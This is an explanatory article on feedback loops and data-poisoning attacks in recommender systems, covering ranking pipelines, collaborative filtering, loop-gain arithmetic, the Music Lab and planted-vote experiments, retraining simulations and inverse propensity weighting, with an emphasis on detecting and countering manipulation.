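# Feedback loops and manipulation attacks in deployed recommender systems: how to find them and what counters them

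## How a recommender learns from its own output, and where outsiders can steer it

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders videos, posts, products, songs, news articles or other items for a particular user. Online shops, streaming services and social networks rely on recommenders because their catalogues are far too large for anyone to browse. Most recommenders draw on records of what people clicked, bought, played, rated, blocked or reported. Each of these records is called an engagement signal.

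People respond mostly to what a recommender shows them, and the operator then trains the next version on those responses. This creates a feedback loop, in which an early mistake can shape the data that should correct it. Outsiders can also influence the loop, because anyone who can open an account and click can contribute training data. Some people do so to promote their own items or demote a rival's.

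### From candidate selection to retraining

A large platform can't run its best model on every item for every request, so it selects items in stages. Each stage narrows the candidates with a more sophisticated model than the last, as *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes.

The social network X is an unusually concrete example because it publishes the code behind its For You feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the release to 20 January 2026. The code's documentation (X, 2026) describes two sources of candidate posts. One holds recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other searches posts from everyone else. One neural network turns the user's engagement history into a list of numbers, a second turns each post into a similar list, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then drop duplicates,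 old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen.

Ranking comes next. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, estimates the probability that this user would take each of 15 actions on a post. They include liking, replying, reposting, lingering, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

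Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a like has weight 1 and a report has weight −20. A post with a 10% chance of a like and no chance of a report scores 0.10, and adding a 1% chance of a report lowers the score to −0.10. After scoring, the system lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, picks the top posts, and removes deleted posts, spam and violent material before display.

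When the platform displays an item to a user, it logs an exposure, whether or not the user responds. In the industrial system that *OneTrans-V2* (2026) evaluates, the log stores every feature as it stood at the moment of exposure. If engineers instead attached today's popularity figures to last week's exposures, the model would train on information that did not exist when the system selected the item. Clicks and orders count towards the label if they arrive within a fixed window, so fake orders that the platform detects only after the window has closed may already be in the training data.

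Finally, the operator retrains the model on the new log and deploys it, and the cycle starts again. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) reduces the cycle to three steps: the system collects data from users, trains a model on that data, and uses the model to choose what users see next.

X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, leaving the transformer to infer relevance from engagement. X runs separate classifiers for spam and policy violations, but it predicts what a user would want to see almost entirely from engagement, which strangers can manufacture.

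### Predicting taste from other people's behaviour

The classic method for turning engagement into predictions is collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of similar users or from similar items. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) illustrates the simplest version with a viewer called Joe. The system finds three people who liked the same films as Joe. All three also liked *Saving Private Ryan*, so the system recommends it first. Two liked *Dune*, so it comes second. This method works without descriptions of the films or any check that the three people are real.

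Matrix factorisation does the same job more compactly. It assigns each user a vector (a list of numbers) p, and each item a vector q of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. The predicted rating is the dot product of the two:

predicted rating = q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … 

One number might correspond to how serious a film is and another to how much action it contains, though many have no obvious meaning. A user at (0.9, −0.2) and a film at (0.8, 0.5) have a dot product of 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. Training finds vectors that reproduce the known ratings with a small squared error, and it penalises large values to keep the model from fitting noise.

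Koren and colleagues also add an offset for each item and each user. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars above average, and Joe rates films 0.3 stars below average, the baseline for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9 stars. An attacker who raises an item's offset raises its predicted rating for every user, while one who shifts the item's vector raises it only for users whose vectors point the same way.

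Star ratings are scarce, however, and most platforms rely on behaviour. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, in which Hu, Koren and Volinsky build a recommender for television shows, notes that viewing records don't reliably show what people dislike. Someone who never watched a show may dislike it, may not have known it existed, or may have been out that evening.

Their solution separates preference from confidence. Preference is 1 if a user watched any of a show and 0 otherwise. Confidence is 1 + αr, where r is the number of times the user watched the show in full and α is a constant, set to 40. One full viewing therefore gives a confidence of 41 and no viewing gives 1, so not watching a show counts as only weak evidence of dislike.

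Although each zero is weak evidence, a show that nobody has come across gets one from every user, and together they lower its predicted appeal. A recommender that relies on that prediction doesn't show it, so the zeros remain. Logging exposures helps because it separates "not shown" from "shown and ignored". Engineers can also divide the weight of each response by its propensity, the probability that the system would show that item to that user, so that responses to rarely shown items count for more.

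The confidence formula is also vulnerable to fraud. An account that plays a show ten times gets a confidence of 401. Hu and colleagues mention a logarithmic alternative that also worked well, which would reduce the effect of repeated plays but do less against an attacker with many accounts. Training repeatedly recomputes each item's vector from the vectors of the users who watched it, so a group of accounts that watch popular cooking shows and one obscure show will pull the obscure show's vector towards those of cooking fans.

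### Four feedback loops

A recommender is in a feedback loop when its decisions influence which data it receives, so retraining alone doesn't create one. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) borrows this distinction from control theory. It calls a system closed-loop if its decisions have this influence and open-loop if they don't, even if data accumulate and the model changes. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) illustrates the difference with two toy film recommenders. One recommends from its own estimates, and can wrongly infer that two users have the same tastes and then give them increasingly similar films. The other recommends at random and doesn't have this problem.

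Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops into five types by the component that the decision affects. For recommenders, a slightly different division into four types is more practical because each type needs a different remedy.

Item popularity reinforces itself, because an item with more clicks gets a higher position, and a higher position brings more clicks. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (2019) proves that in a model of this kind the ranking eventually settles, and that it can settle with worse links above better ones. In *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*, Germano and Sobbrio (2018) derive an effect they call the advantage of the fewer, which can help fringe claims. If only a few websites carry a claim, the readers who want it concentrate on those sites. The sites then rise in the ranking and attract more readers, so together they can receive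 more traffic than a larger number of sites with the same message would.

But in the same model, popularity ranking leads readers to the truth more often than random ranking does, provided their clicks carry enough information. Popularity also rarely comes from one component. The primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a compound loop that runs through search, browsing, the front page and recommendations, each with its own bias. After a fix to the recommender, the other channels may still be adding to the same popularity counts.

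Exposure to recommended items may change what a person likes. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) separates two effects that people often confuse. It defines an "echo chamber" as a change in the user's interest through repeated exposure, and a "filter bubble" as the system's selection of limited content. In the paper's simulation, a recommender shows five items at each step. Clicking an item raises the user's interest in it by a small fixed amount, and not clicking lowers it by the same amount.

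They compared five ways of choosing which items to show over 5,000 steps. Interests drifted fastest under a rule that always picked the most strongly reinforcing items, and next fastest under a rule with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests. Drift was slower under two standard methods that mix in exploration, which means deliberately showing items the system is unsure about. It was slowest under random selection, but interests still drifted. Better prediction made the drift worse, and adding exploration to an accurate model can also speed it up by uncovering the items that reinforce themselves most. In their analysis, the more dependable remedy is to limit how often a user sees any one item, which requires a steady supply of new items.

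These results follow from an assumption about how tastes respond to clicks, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the real dynamics are usually unknown. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) makes a different assumption and finds a similarly extreme result, in which a recommender that never explores keeps offering one type of item and the user grows to prefer that type over any other. These models explain how a taste loop could work, but measuring its strength requires experiments on people.

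**Producers.** Creators, sellers and publishers watch what gets exposure and make more of it. Pagan and colleagues call it an "adversarial feedback loop" when the people subject to a decision react strategically, even if they do so legitimately. In their example, a college publishes its admission rule, and some applicants become better students while others practise for the admission test and improve only their scores. Producers can likewise make a better video or just a better thumbnail, and a recommender that measures clicks may reward both equally. Retraining doesn't undo this loop, because the catalogue has changed.

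Only items that the system shows can receive feedback, so the model's current predictions determine what training data it gets next. Pagan and colleagues compare this to a hiring algorithm that gets data on the skills of only the candidates it hired. The user population can also change. In one of their simulations, 1,000 users began almost evenly split between two groups. Users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained. The less interested group fell from 504 people to 89 over 10,000 steps.

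This loop can also be hard to detect. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, point out that the same selective feedback enters both the training set and the test set, so a model can look accurate on data that its predecessors filtered. They screened 347 papers on countermeasures and found only 24 that tested a method over repeated rounds, in simulation or on live users. They also cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies had used offline tests without any model updates. There is therefore much less evidence that fixes keep working over repeated updates than that they work once.

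Several feedback loops can operate at once in one product. A song that gets an undeserved boost may gain plays, attract some lasting fans, inspire imitators and supply most of the next month's training data. Resetting its play count would correct only the first of these effects.

### Two equal items and a small lead

A simple invented example shows how much the strength of a loop matters. Two equally good items compete for exposure. Let s be the first item's share of the clicks in the last round. The recommender gives it this share of exposure in the next round:

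next exposure share = sᵃ / (sᵃ + (1 − s)ᵃ)

Since the items are equally good, clicks follow exposure, and the result becomes the new s. The exponent a sets how strongly the recommender favours the leader. A lead stays the same when a = 1, but when a = 2 the leader's odds square each round, so a share of 0.55 becomes 0.60, then 0.69, then 0.83.

Loop gain is the factor that multiplies a small lead in each turn of the loop. The lead grows if the gain is above 1 and shrinks toward zero if it is below 1. In this example, the gain near an even split equals *a*.

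If the recommender assigns a fraction e of all exposure at random, half to each item, only the remaining 1 − e follows the formula, so the gain near an even split falls to (1 − e)a. An even split is stable if that product is below 1. This requires e above 1 − 1/1.2, or about 0.17, for a = 1.2, and above 0.5 for a = 2.

| Favouring of the leader (a) | Random exposure (e) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
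|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Even too little exploration limits the leader. With a = 2 and a fifth of exposure assigned at random, the leader levels off at 0.89 instead of taking everything. A gain only slightly above 1 is easy to miss. With no exploration, the leader takes 12 rounds to pass 0.83 when a = 1.2, compared with three rounds to reach it when a = 2, so a week-long test might show nothing alarming. When the gain is slightly below 1, an accidental lead shrinks slowly. At the gain of 0.96 in the bottom row, it takes about 17 rounds to halve.

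The initial 0.55 could arise by chance or from an attack. If each item has 100 clicks, adding about 22 fake clicks to one of them gives it 122 out of 222, or 0.55. The loop then amplifies that lead without further effort from the attacker. By the third round the favoured item has 83% of the clicks, and those clicks come from real people, so deleting the 22 fake ones at that point would barely change its position.

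The example counts only the last round, but many rankings add up clicks over an item's whole life. Mathematicians have studied that case as balls falling into bins, where a bin holding n balls receives the next one with probability proportional to nᵖ. Oliveira (2018), in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, summarises the known results. If p is above 1, one bin eventually gets every further ball. If p is below 1, the shares even out. If p equals 1, the shares settle at a random split that differs from run to run.

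Oliveira shows that, for p above ½, the starting lead needed to noticeably change a bin's chances of ending up ahead is on the order of the square root of the number of balls already there. That is about 10 clicks when there are 100 past clicks (10% of the total) and about 1,000 when there are a million (0.1%). An attacker in a close contest therefore needs more fake clicks as traffic grows, but that number grows far more slowly than the traffic. Oliveira also shows that a large early lead can last a very long time even where feedback is too weak to create a permanent leader.

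Real catalogues have thousands of items of unequal quality, and no platform publishes its value of a. Exploration also uses up exposure on items that users may not want. Still, the example suggests why the size of an attack is a poor guide to the damage, since the same 22 clicks are a nuisance in one system and decisive in another.

### Describing an attacker

Security researchers use "data poisoning" to mean the deliberate corruption of training data. An older name for poisoning through fake user profiles is "shilling attack". *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu et al., 2024) describes attackers by their goals, knowledge, costs and need to stay hidden. For deployed systems, it also helps to specify which inputs the attacker can reach.

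Some attackers want to degrade recommendations in general, perhaps to hurt a competing platform. Most want to raise the exposure of particular items (a push attack) or lower it (a nuke attack), either for everyone or for a chosen audience.

Attackers usually know little about the model. *IndirectAD* (2025) assumes an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm but has part of the training data, since companies such as Amazon and the games store Steam have released parts of their datasets. Attackers usually work around this by building a substitute model, designing the attack against it, and hoping it also works on the real one. Researchers often treat the design as an optimisation problem in which they solve for the fake data.

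Access is the part an operator controls most directly. An attacker may be able to open new accounts. Existing accounts, real or hijacked, can supply clicks, plays, purchases and ratings. Sellers and authors can write item text, and in *DrunkAgent* (2025), an attack on recommenders built from language models, the attacker changes only the target item's description. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) combines fake profiles with written reviews. Where a report or a block lowers a post's score, as on X, a group may be able to suppress a rival's posts by reporting them together. An operator can't just switch off the report and block buttons, because they are an important defence for ordinary users.

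The attack budget is the number of fake accounts or actions an attacker can use. Papers commonly express it as a share of users, and *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) fixes it at 1%. That is 60 accounts on a research dataset of 6,000 people, but 2 million on a service with 200 million users. *IndirectAD* acknowledges that an attack with few fake profiles takes fewer resources, but that its experiments don't test whether those profiles would get past a platform's defences against abuse. Published success rates therefore measure how vulnerable a model is once it has taken in the fake data, and are little guide to how hard it is to get the data in.

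Users can also coordinate without hostile intent. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) proposes that music fans coordinate their behaviour so that a streaming service recommends emerging artists more often. A fraudster would use the same mechanism. Whether the platform should resist it depends on who is acting and what they have disclosed, and engagement data alone is not enough to decide.

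### Five questions for any case

Accidental loops and deliberate attacks meet in the same pipeline, so the same five questions apply to both.

1. **What is the loop?** The answer should name whatever carries over from one round to the next: a click count, a person's taste, a producer's habits or a training set. In the two-item example it is last round's click share.

2. **Which inputs can an outsider write?** Clicks, in the example. On a real platform the list might include reviews, item descriptions, follows and reports, and the cost of each matters as much as its existence.

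3. **How large is the gain?** The cleanest way to find out is to give some randomly chosen items a small boost, keep a comparable group out of it as a holdout, and see whether the difference between the two grows or fades after the boost ends. Without an experiment, early leads are hard to interpret, because good items also tend to pull ahead.

4. **Where can the operator cut it?** In the example the operator could filter out fake clicks before counting them, make the ranking favour the leader less, or reserve some exposure for random selection. Filtering removes the push. The other two measures reduce the gain, so they also help against pushes that nobody detected.

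5. **What would show a recurrence?** A useful monitor compares an item's performance under normal ranking with its performance under random exposure. If its share of clicks keeps climbing in the ranked feed while its click rate under random exposure stays flat, position is a likelier explanation than appeal.

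## Planted popularity in song charts and comment votes

A popularity loop is easiest to measure when the experimenter controls what people can see of each other's choices. Three experiments published between 2006 and 2013 did this, two on a music site that sociologists had built for the purpose and one on a live news site. None involved a personalised recommender, and the sites look primitive now, but researchers were still copying the designs in 2026.

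### Eight copies of one song chart

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports on the 14,341 people who used Music Lab, a music site that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Most of them came from a website popular with American teenagers. Visitors picked a song from a menu, gave it one to five stars while it played, and could then download it for free.

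The software randomly assigned 20% of visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest equally among eight "worlds", where visitors also saw each song's download count. Each world's counts started at zero and included only downloads made in that world.

The first of two runs, with 7,149 people, showed the songs in a grid in random order. The second, with 7,192 people, showed them in a single column. In the eight worlds, this column was sorted by downloads, so popular songs gained a better position as well as a higher download count.

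Salganik and colleagues tracked two outcomes, both computed from each song's share of downloads. One was the Gini coefficient, which measures concentration and runs from 0 (every song has the same share) to nearly 1 (one song has everything). The other, which they call unpredictability, is the average gap between a song's shares in two different worlds:

unpredictability = average of |share in world j − share in world k| over all songs and all pairs of worlds

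Some gap would appear by chance even if nobody copied anybody, because each world had only about 700 visitors, at least half of them downloaded nothing, and in the first run the average song got about 17 downloads per world. To see how much of the gap was noise, the researchers made the independent group twice as large as a world, split it at random into halves 1,000 times, and measured the gap between the halves.

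In both runs, songs' shares were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and they differed more between worlds than between the random halves. Inequality and unpredictability were higher in the second run. The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly in the worlds, and its least favourite songs rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

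Comparing the two runs gives weaker evidence than the comparisons within each run, because the layout changed along with the sorting and the share of female participants went from 36% to 74%. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a rerun with language models in place of listeners. It removes the layout problem by using a list throughout and changing only its order, and it also uses newly generated songs. As its title indicates, the models herded too, but their behavior doesn't settle how much the sorting mattered to teenagers in 2005.

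### What a single history hides

An invented example with two songs and four worlds shows why the eight worlds were necessary. In market X, song A gets 80% of the downloads in every world. In market Y, where luck decides the winner, song A gets 80% in two worlds and song B gets 80% in the other two. The Gini coefficient is 0.30 in every world of both markets, but unpredictability is 0 in market X and 0.40 in market Y.

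A platform has the log of only one world. If song A has 80% of the downloads in that log, the operator can't tell which market produced that share, and another million downloads from the same world wouldn't help. Salganik and colleagues point out that hindsight makes this worse, because people who can see each other's choices appear to agree about what is good, which makes the winner's success look predictable.

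The independent group's choices measure how much each song appeals to this audience when nobody can see what others chose. If song A gets 55% of the choices in that group and 80% in every world, the loop has exaggerated a real difference in appeal. If it gets 50% in that group and wins in half the worlds, the loop has created a hit without any difference in appeal.

### Turning the chart upside down

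In a follow-up to the Music Lab experiment, Salganik and Watts (2008, *Leading the Herd Astray*) inverted the songs' true popularity on a similar site with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits and hits appeared to be failures. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs won back their popularity in the long run. People also downloaded fewer songs overall when the chart was false.

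*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Many people follow the crowd, but a substantial number choose what they think is best. Their choices make the better option more popular, which gives others a reason to choose it, so it can take the lead even if only a small minority chose it at first.

Recovery requires people to come across the better option. All 48 songs in Music Lab were on one menu, so a determined listener could reach the bottom. In a catalogue of millions, a low-ranked item may get no exposure, so recovery on a large platform could be slower than in the experiment, or might not happen.

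### One random vote

The third experiment ran for five months on a working news-aggregation site. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave some new comments a single upvote, gave others a single downvote, and left the rest alone. MIT News puts the total at 101,281 comments. Compared with leaving a comment alone, planting an upvote made the next person to see it 32% more likely to upvote it and raised its final score by 25% on average.

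The mean score on the site was 1.9, so 25% is about half a point. One fake vote brought in roughly half a real one. Comments with a planted upvote were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10 or more, according to Aral's article *The Problem With Online Ratings* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

A planted downvote attracted further downvotes, but it also attracted upvotes from people who thought the low score undeserved, and the two cancelled out. The commenters' friends were especially quick to add these upvotes. Users of the site also generally preferred upvoting to downvoting, so anything that drew attention to a comment, even a bad score, tended to bring in upvotes.

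By contrast, comments with planted upvotes got no more downvotes than untouched ones, according to the original paper, as quoted in *Meta*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. This is probably because correcting an undeserved upvote takes a downvote, and users in the study were less willing to downvote than to upvote.

At least part of the increase in upvotes came from people changing their opinions. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team found little evidence that the extra upvotes came from cheerful people who would otherwise not have voted. The team observed the same users repeatedly and could see that groups of users cast a larger proportion of upvotes when a comment already had one.

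Users don't always seem to correct planted downvotes. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar test on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. They planted votes after a random delay of up to an hour, recorded the scores four days later and subtracted their own votes. The effect of their downvotes persisted, especially on comments.

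| Site and type of item | Items in the test | Final score after a planted upvote | Final score after a planted downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| News site, comments | 101,281 | 25% higher | About the same as untouched comments |
| Reddit, posts | 93,019 | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Reddit, comments | 96,486 | No clear change in the average | 37% lower |

Ranking may explain the difference. The news site in the earlier experiment didn't sort comments by popularity, so a comment with a bad score stayed where users who might correct the score could see it. Reddit sorts comments by score and by default shows only the top 200, so a downvoted comment can disappear from view before anyone corrects its score. But the experiments differed in other ways too. For instance, friends did much of the correcting on the news site, and Reddit had almost no friendships between users.

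The results suggest that attackers can boost their own item more dependably than they can push down a rival's, except where a low score also reduces how often the item is shown. Aral notes that deleting a fake review leaves behind the real reviews it influenced.

### Running the test on a live platform

The random-vote experiment is the easiest for an operator to copy because it needs only one version of the site. To measure loop gain, the operator gives randomly chosen items a head start and compares their totals with those of a holdout group, after subtracting the head start itself. The test needs many items. Even with about 30,000 posts in each group, a few huge successes dominated the Reddit averages, so it's wise to check the whole distribution as well as the mean.

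*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) uses a more efficient design to study AI agents choosing among 114 scientific abstracts. The researchers first let agents choose without seeing selection counts, and picked 20 papers of middling appeal. They then created ten pairs of communities. For each pair, they randomly divided the 20 papers into two sets of ten, and gave the papers in each set a head start of five selections apiece in a different community. They could therefore compare the same paper with and without the head start, which removes the effect of differences in quality between papers.

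A shop could do the same with products and two random groups of customers, provided each group has its own counters. If both groups feed the same counter, the head start affects both of them and distorts the comparison. The estimate also applies only to the situation the operator tested. When half the eligible items get a boost, they compete with each other, so an item boosted alone might gain more.

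An experimenter must also choose what to randomise. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, an upvote both signals approval and changes what the ranking shows. *Good Question!* (2026) is a field experiment that randomised upvotes there, and a main subject of the study is how these two effects are entangled. An operator who controls the software can separate them by changing the displayed count for some items and the position for others. Changing only the position, or hiding true counts from a random group, also avoids showing customers false numbers.

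### Hiding counts, delaying them and shuffling the order

If visible counts drive the loop, a platform can hide them. In 2013, Reddit let moderators hide the scores of new comments for a set period to reduce bandwagon voting. But if the ranking still uses the hidden scores, early leaders keep their better positions and the loop can continue.

Counts also contain information that people want. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) measured the value of that information with 2,279 online workers. They could pay to take one of two quizzes that paid for correct answers, or choose a safe alternative. In the markets with ratings, people arrived one at a time and saw the average stars and number of reviews that earlier participants had left. Each version with ratings ran in 14 separate markets of 30 people, much like Music Lab's worlds.

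Ratings helped when one quiz was easier for everyone, so hiding them would have removed that benefit. Among the last 15 people in each market, 73% of buyers chose the easier quiz, compared with 32% of buyers who saw no ratings, and average earnings were 14% higher.

When one quiz suited people under 30 and the other suited people over 50, ratings did not change average earnings. Markets still tipped towards one quiz or the other, and more often towards the young people's quiz when more young people had arrived early. One quiz's share varied between markets with a standard deviation of 0.26, twice the 0.13 expected by chance. The age group that the ratings happened to favour gained relative to the other.

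Bohren and colleagues then withheld each quiz's rating until it had five reviews. This removed the influence of early arrivals' ages, but it neither raised earnings nor reduced the spread between markets. The outcome now depended on which quiz reached five reviews first. A delay can thus replace one source of chance with another, so an operator who introduces one should check that parallel groups become more alike.

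Showing people the ratings from their own age group worked better. The last 15 people in each market earned 13% more than their counterparts who saw the pooled ratings. This remedy requires knowing which groups differ in taste, and it leaves each group with fewer ratings to learn from.

Showing items in random order weakens the advantage that planted votes give an item by moving it up the list. In an experiment by Lerman and Hogg, summarised by Glenski and Weninger, people read and rated posts shown in various orders. Random order gave the least biased ratings but exposed people to a lot of uninteresting material. Sorting by popularity made the outcome depend heavily on small early differences. A sensible compromise is to randomise the order for a small share of visits and use those responses to check the ranking everyone else sees.

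Creators see popularity counts too. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), participants who could see popularity information preferred to build on ideas that were already popular, and their changes to those ideas were less disruptive. Hiding counts only from the audience would not remove this effect.

### From shared charts to personal feeds

Everyone in a Music Lab world saw the same download counts, and in the second run they also saw the same chart. A personalised feed has no shared chart, and a fake click may help an item only with users of similar tastes, so we can't assume that a figure like the 25% from a comment section applies to such a feed.

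Parallel worlds are also harder to build for such a feed. If one model learns from all the groups, a head start in one group changes the recommendations in the others, so the operator would have to train a separate model for each group. Music Lab could not show whether repeated exposure changes a person's taste, because each person took part only once.

*Beyond the Stars* includes personal recommendations. The researchers fitted a simple model to the results of people who had seen no ratings, then used it to recommend each newcomer the quiz with the higher predicted earnings, which was always the one for their age group. Of those who got a recommendation, 91% followed it, and they earned about as much as people who saw ratings from their own age group. But the model was never retrained on the results of people who got its recommendations, so there was no feedback loop to measure. Bohren and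 colleagues suggest retraining it this way, but they didn't test that version.

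## Retraining on its own data: simulated shops and live tests of exploration

Few researchers can repeatedly retrain a live recommender, so most study retraining in simulations. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) builds an artificial shop from real Amazon purchase histories and retrains its recommender every month on purchases the recommender has influenced. The follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), adds music listening and follows customers month by month, which changes the interpretation of one of the first paper's main results.

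### Two simulated years in a shop

The purchase histories came from US customers who volunteered them. The 2025 simulation used 2,191 customers and treated 1,561 product categories, such as vitamins, as the items. The 2026 version used 1,021 customers and 1,448 items, plus 366 users of the music site Last.fm and 9,254 artists. Both versions follow the same steps:

1. Train the recommender on the first months of real data.
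2. On each simulated day, take the people who bought something that day in reality, and have each of them choose the same number of items.
3. For each choice, follow the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. The person then picks from a personal list of 20 items, and is more likely to pick those with higher scores.
4. Otherwise, let the person choose without the recommender. Of the options, 40% are generally popular items, 40% are items the person already buys often, and 20% are random items the person has never bought.
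5. At the end of the month, add the simulated choices to the data and retrain. Repeat for 24 months.

Barlacchi and colleagues varied the adoption rate from 0, where nobody follows the recommender, to 1, where everybody always does. They repeated the simulation with several standard recommenders.

They used the Gini coefficient in two ways. The collective Gini measures how unequally total sales are spread across items. The individual Gini measures how unequally one customer's purchases are spread across the items they buy, averaged over all customers. The individual Gini doesn't measure how many different items people buy, so someone who only buys coffee gets a 0, the same as someone who buys 50 things once each. They also measured the overlap between two customers' purchases, which is the number of items both bought divided by the number that at least one of them bought.

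### How purchases even out while demand concentrates

An invented example shows how the two Gini coefficients can move in opposite directions. Three customers make ten purchases each. Each buys a different favourite (tea, soap or rope) eight times and vitamins twice. A recommender then leads each of them to buy vitamins five times and their favourite five times.

| | Tea | Soap | Rope | Vitamins | Individual Gini | Collective Gini |
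|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| After | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0.25 |

Each customer now spreads their purchases more evenly, but vitamins have gone from the least popular item to half of all sales.

The 2025 simulation produced the same pattern. Compared with no adoption, full adoption lowered the average individual Gini by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. Collective diversity fell under every recommender except NeuMF, and the largest drop was 28%, under LightGCN. At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular items, so sales of everything else stopped, and the average overlap between customers more than doubled. NeuMF was the most accurate recommender in the comparison, yet it left collective diversity about the same and reduced the overlap by up to a third.

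An earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, cited by Barlacchi and colleagues, gives some support for this pattern outside the simulation. In a real online shop, collaborative filtering also made individual purchases more diverse and total purchases less so. In the simulation, most of the individual change came from medium and heavy buyers. Light buyers hardly changed, perhaps because the recommenders had too little data on them.

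Results in the 2026 paper suggest that the share of the catalogue a recommender covers, which an operator can calculate before launch, may warn that it will concentrate demand. Under the recommender SpectralCF, the collective Gini for the Amazon data was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. In an accuracy test before the simulation, SpectralCF had recommended less than 2% of the catalogue. The two other recommenders that concentrated demand most sharply had recommended 4% and 7%, while the remaining five had recommended between 39% and 71%. This share may be less useful on other data, since concentration on Last.fm changed much less under any recommender.

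These comparisons all describe the end of the two years. When Barlacchi and colleagues held the adoption rate fixed and followed customers over the whole period, individual diversity fell steadily in both datasets. Higher adoption gave customers more varied purchases at the start, but their purchases then narrowed much as everyone else's did. A shop that compared heavy and light users of its recommender at a single moment could conclude that recommendations broaden purchases, even while everyone's purchases were narrowing.

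The recommender may not cause all of this narrowing, which appeared at every adoption rate, including zero. When the simulated customers choose for themselves, 40% of their options are things they already buy often, so the simulation has some repetition built in.

### Fixes over many rounds

A countermeasure can work at first but fail in the long run as the recommender keeps learning. Stoecker and colleagues cite an example from a simulated service that suggests social connections. Only 10 of the 24 studies in their review included a test on real users, and those tests mostly measured performance, such as click rates, rather than fairness.

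A 2026 simulation is more encouraging. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach ran two common fixes through about 50 rounds of retraining. Both reorder a finished list of recommendations. xQuAD moves less popular items up, and Calibration matches the list's mix of popular and obscure items to the mix in the user's history. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how far each fix can override the original order.

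On a dense set of film ratings, with about 96 ratings per user, both fixes kept reducing popularity bias throughout the simulation, but they needed weights of 0.6 or 0.8 to have a notable effect. On sparser data from the review site Epinions, the effect was sometimes small even at those weights. The simulated users picked at random from a list of 30 items and gave nearly everything around four stars, so we can't tell from the results whether real people would have liked the items that moved up.

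### Weighting responses by their propensity

Engineers can also correct the data that the recommendations produce, without changing what people see. The standard method is inverse propensity weighting, which weights each response by 1/p, where p is the probability that the user was shown the item.

Suppose a film has 100 potential viewers. Fifty are fans of the genre and have an 80% chance of liking it. The other 50 have a 20% chance, so the true average is 50%. The recommender shows the film to each fan with probability 0.9 and to each of the others with probability 0.1. On average, 45 fans see it and 36 of them like it, while five of the others see it and one likes it. The raw figure is 37 likes from 50 viewers, or 74%. Weighting the likes gives the right answer:

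estimate = (36/0.9 + 1/0.1) / 100 = (40 + 10) / 100 = 0.50

To see why this works in general, let o be 1 if the system shows the item to a user and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be the response the user would give. The estimate adds up o × y/p over all users. Since o equals 1 with probability p, the average value of o × y/p is p × y/p, which is y.

The method is only right on average, though, and with tiny propensities its estimate from a single log can be badly wrong. Suppose the propensity for the 50 non-fans falls from 0.1 to 0.001. About 95% of the time, none of them sees the film, and the estimate is around 0.40. About 1% of the time, one of them sees it and likes it. That one response has a weight of 1,000 and pushes the estimate to about 10.4, which would mean that 1,040% of viewers like the film. For a viewer who is certain to like the film, the variance of the weighted response is (1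 − p)/p, which is 9 when p is 0.1 and 999 when p is 0.001.

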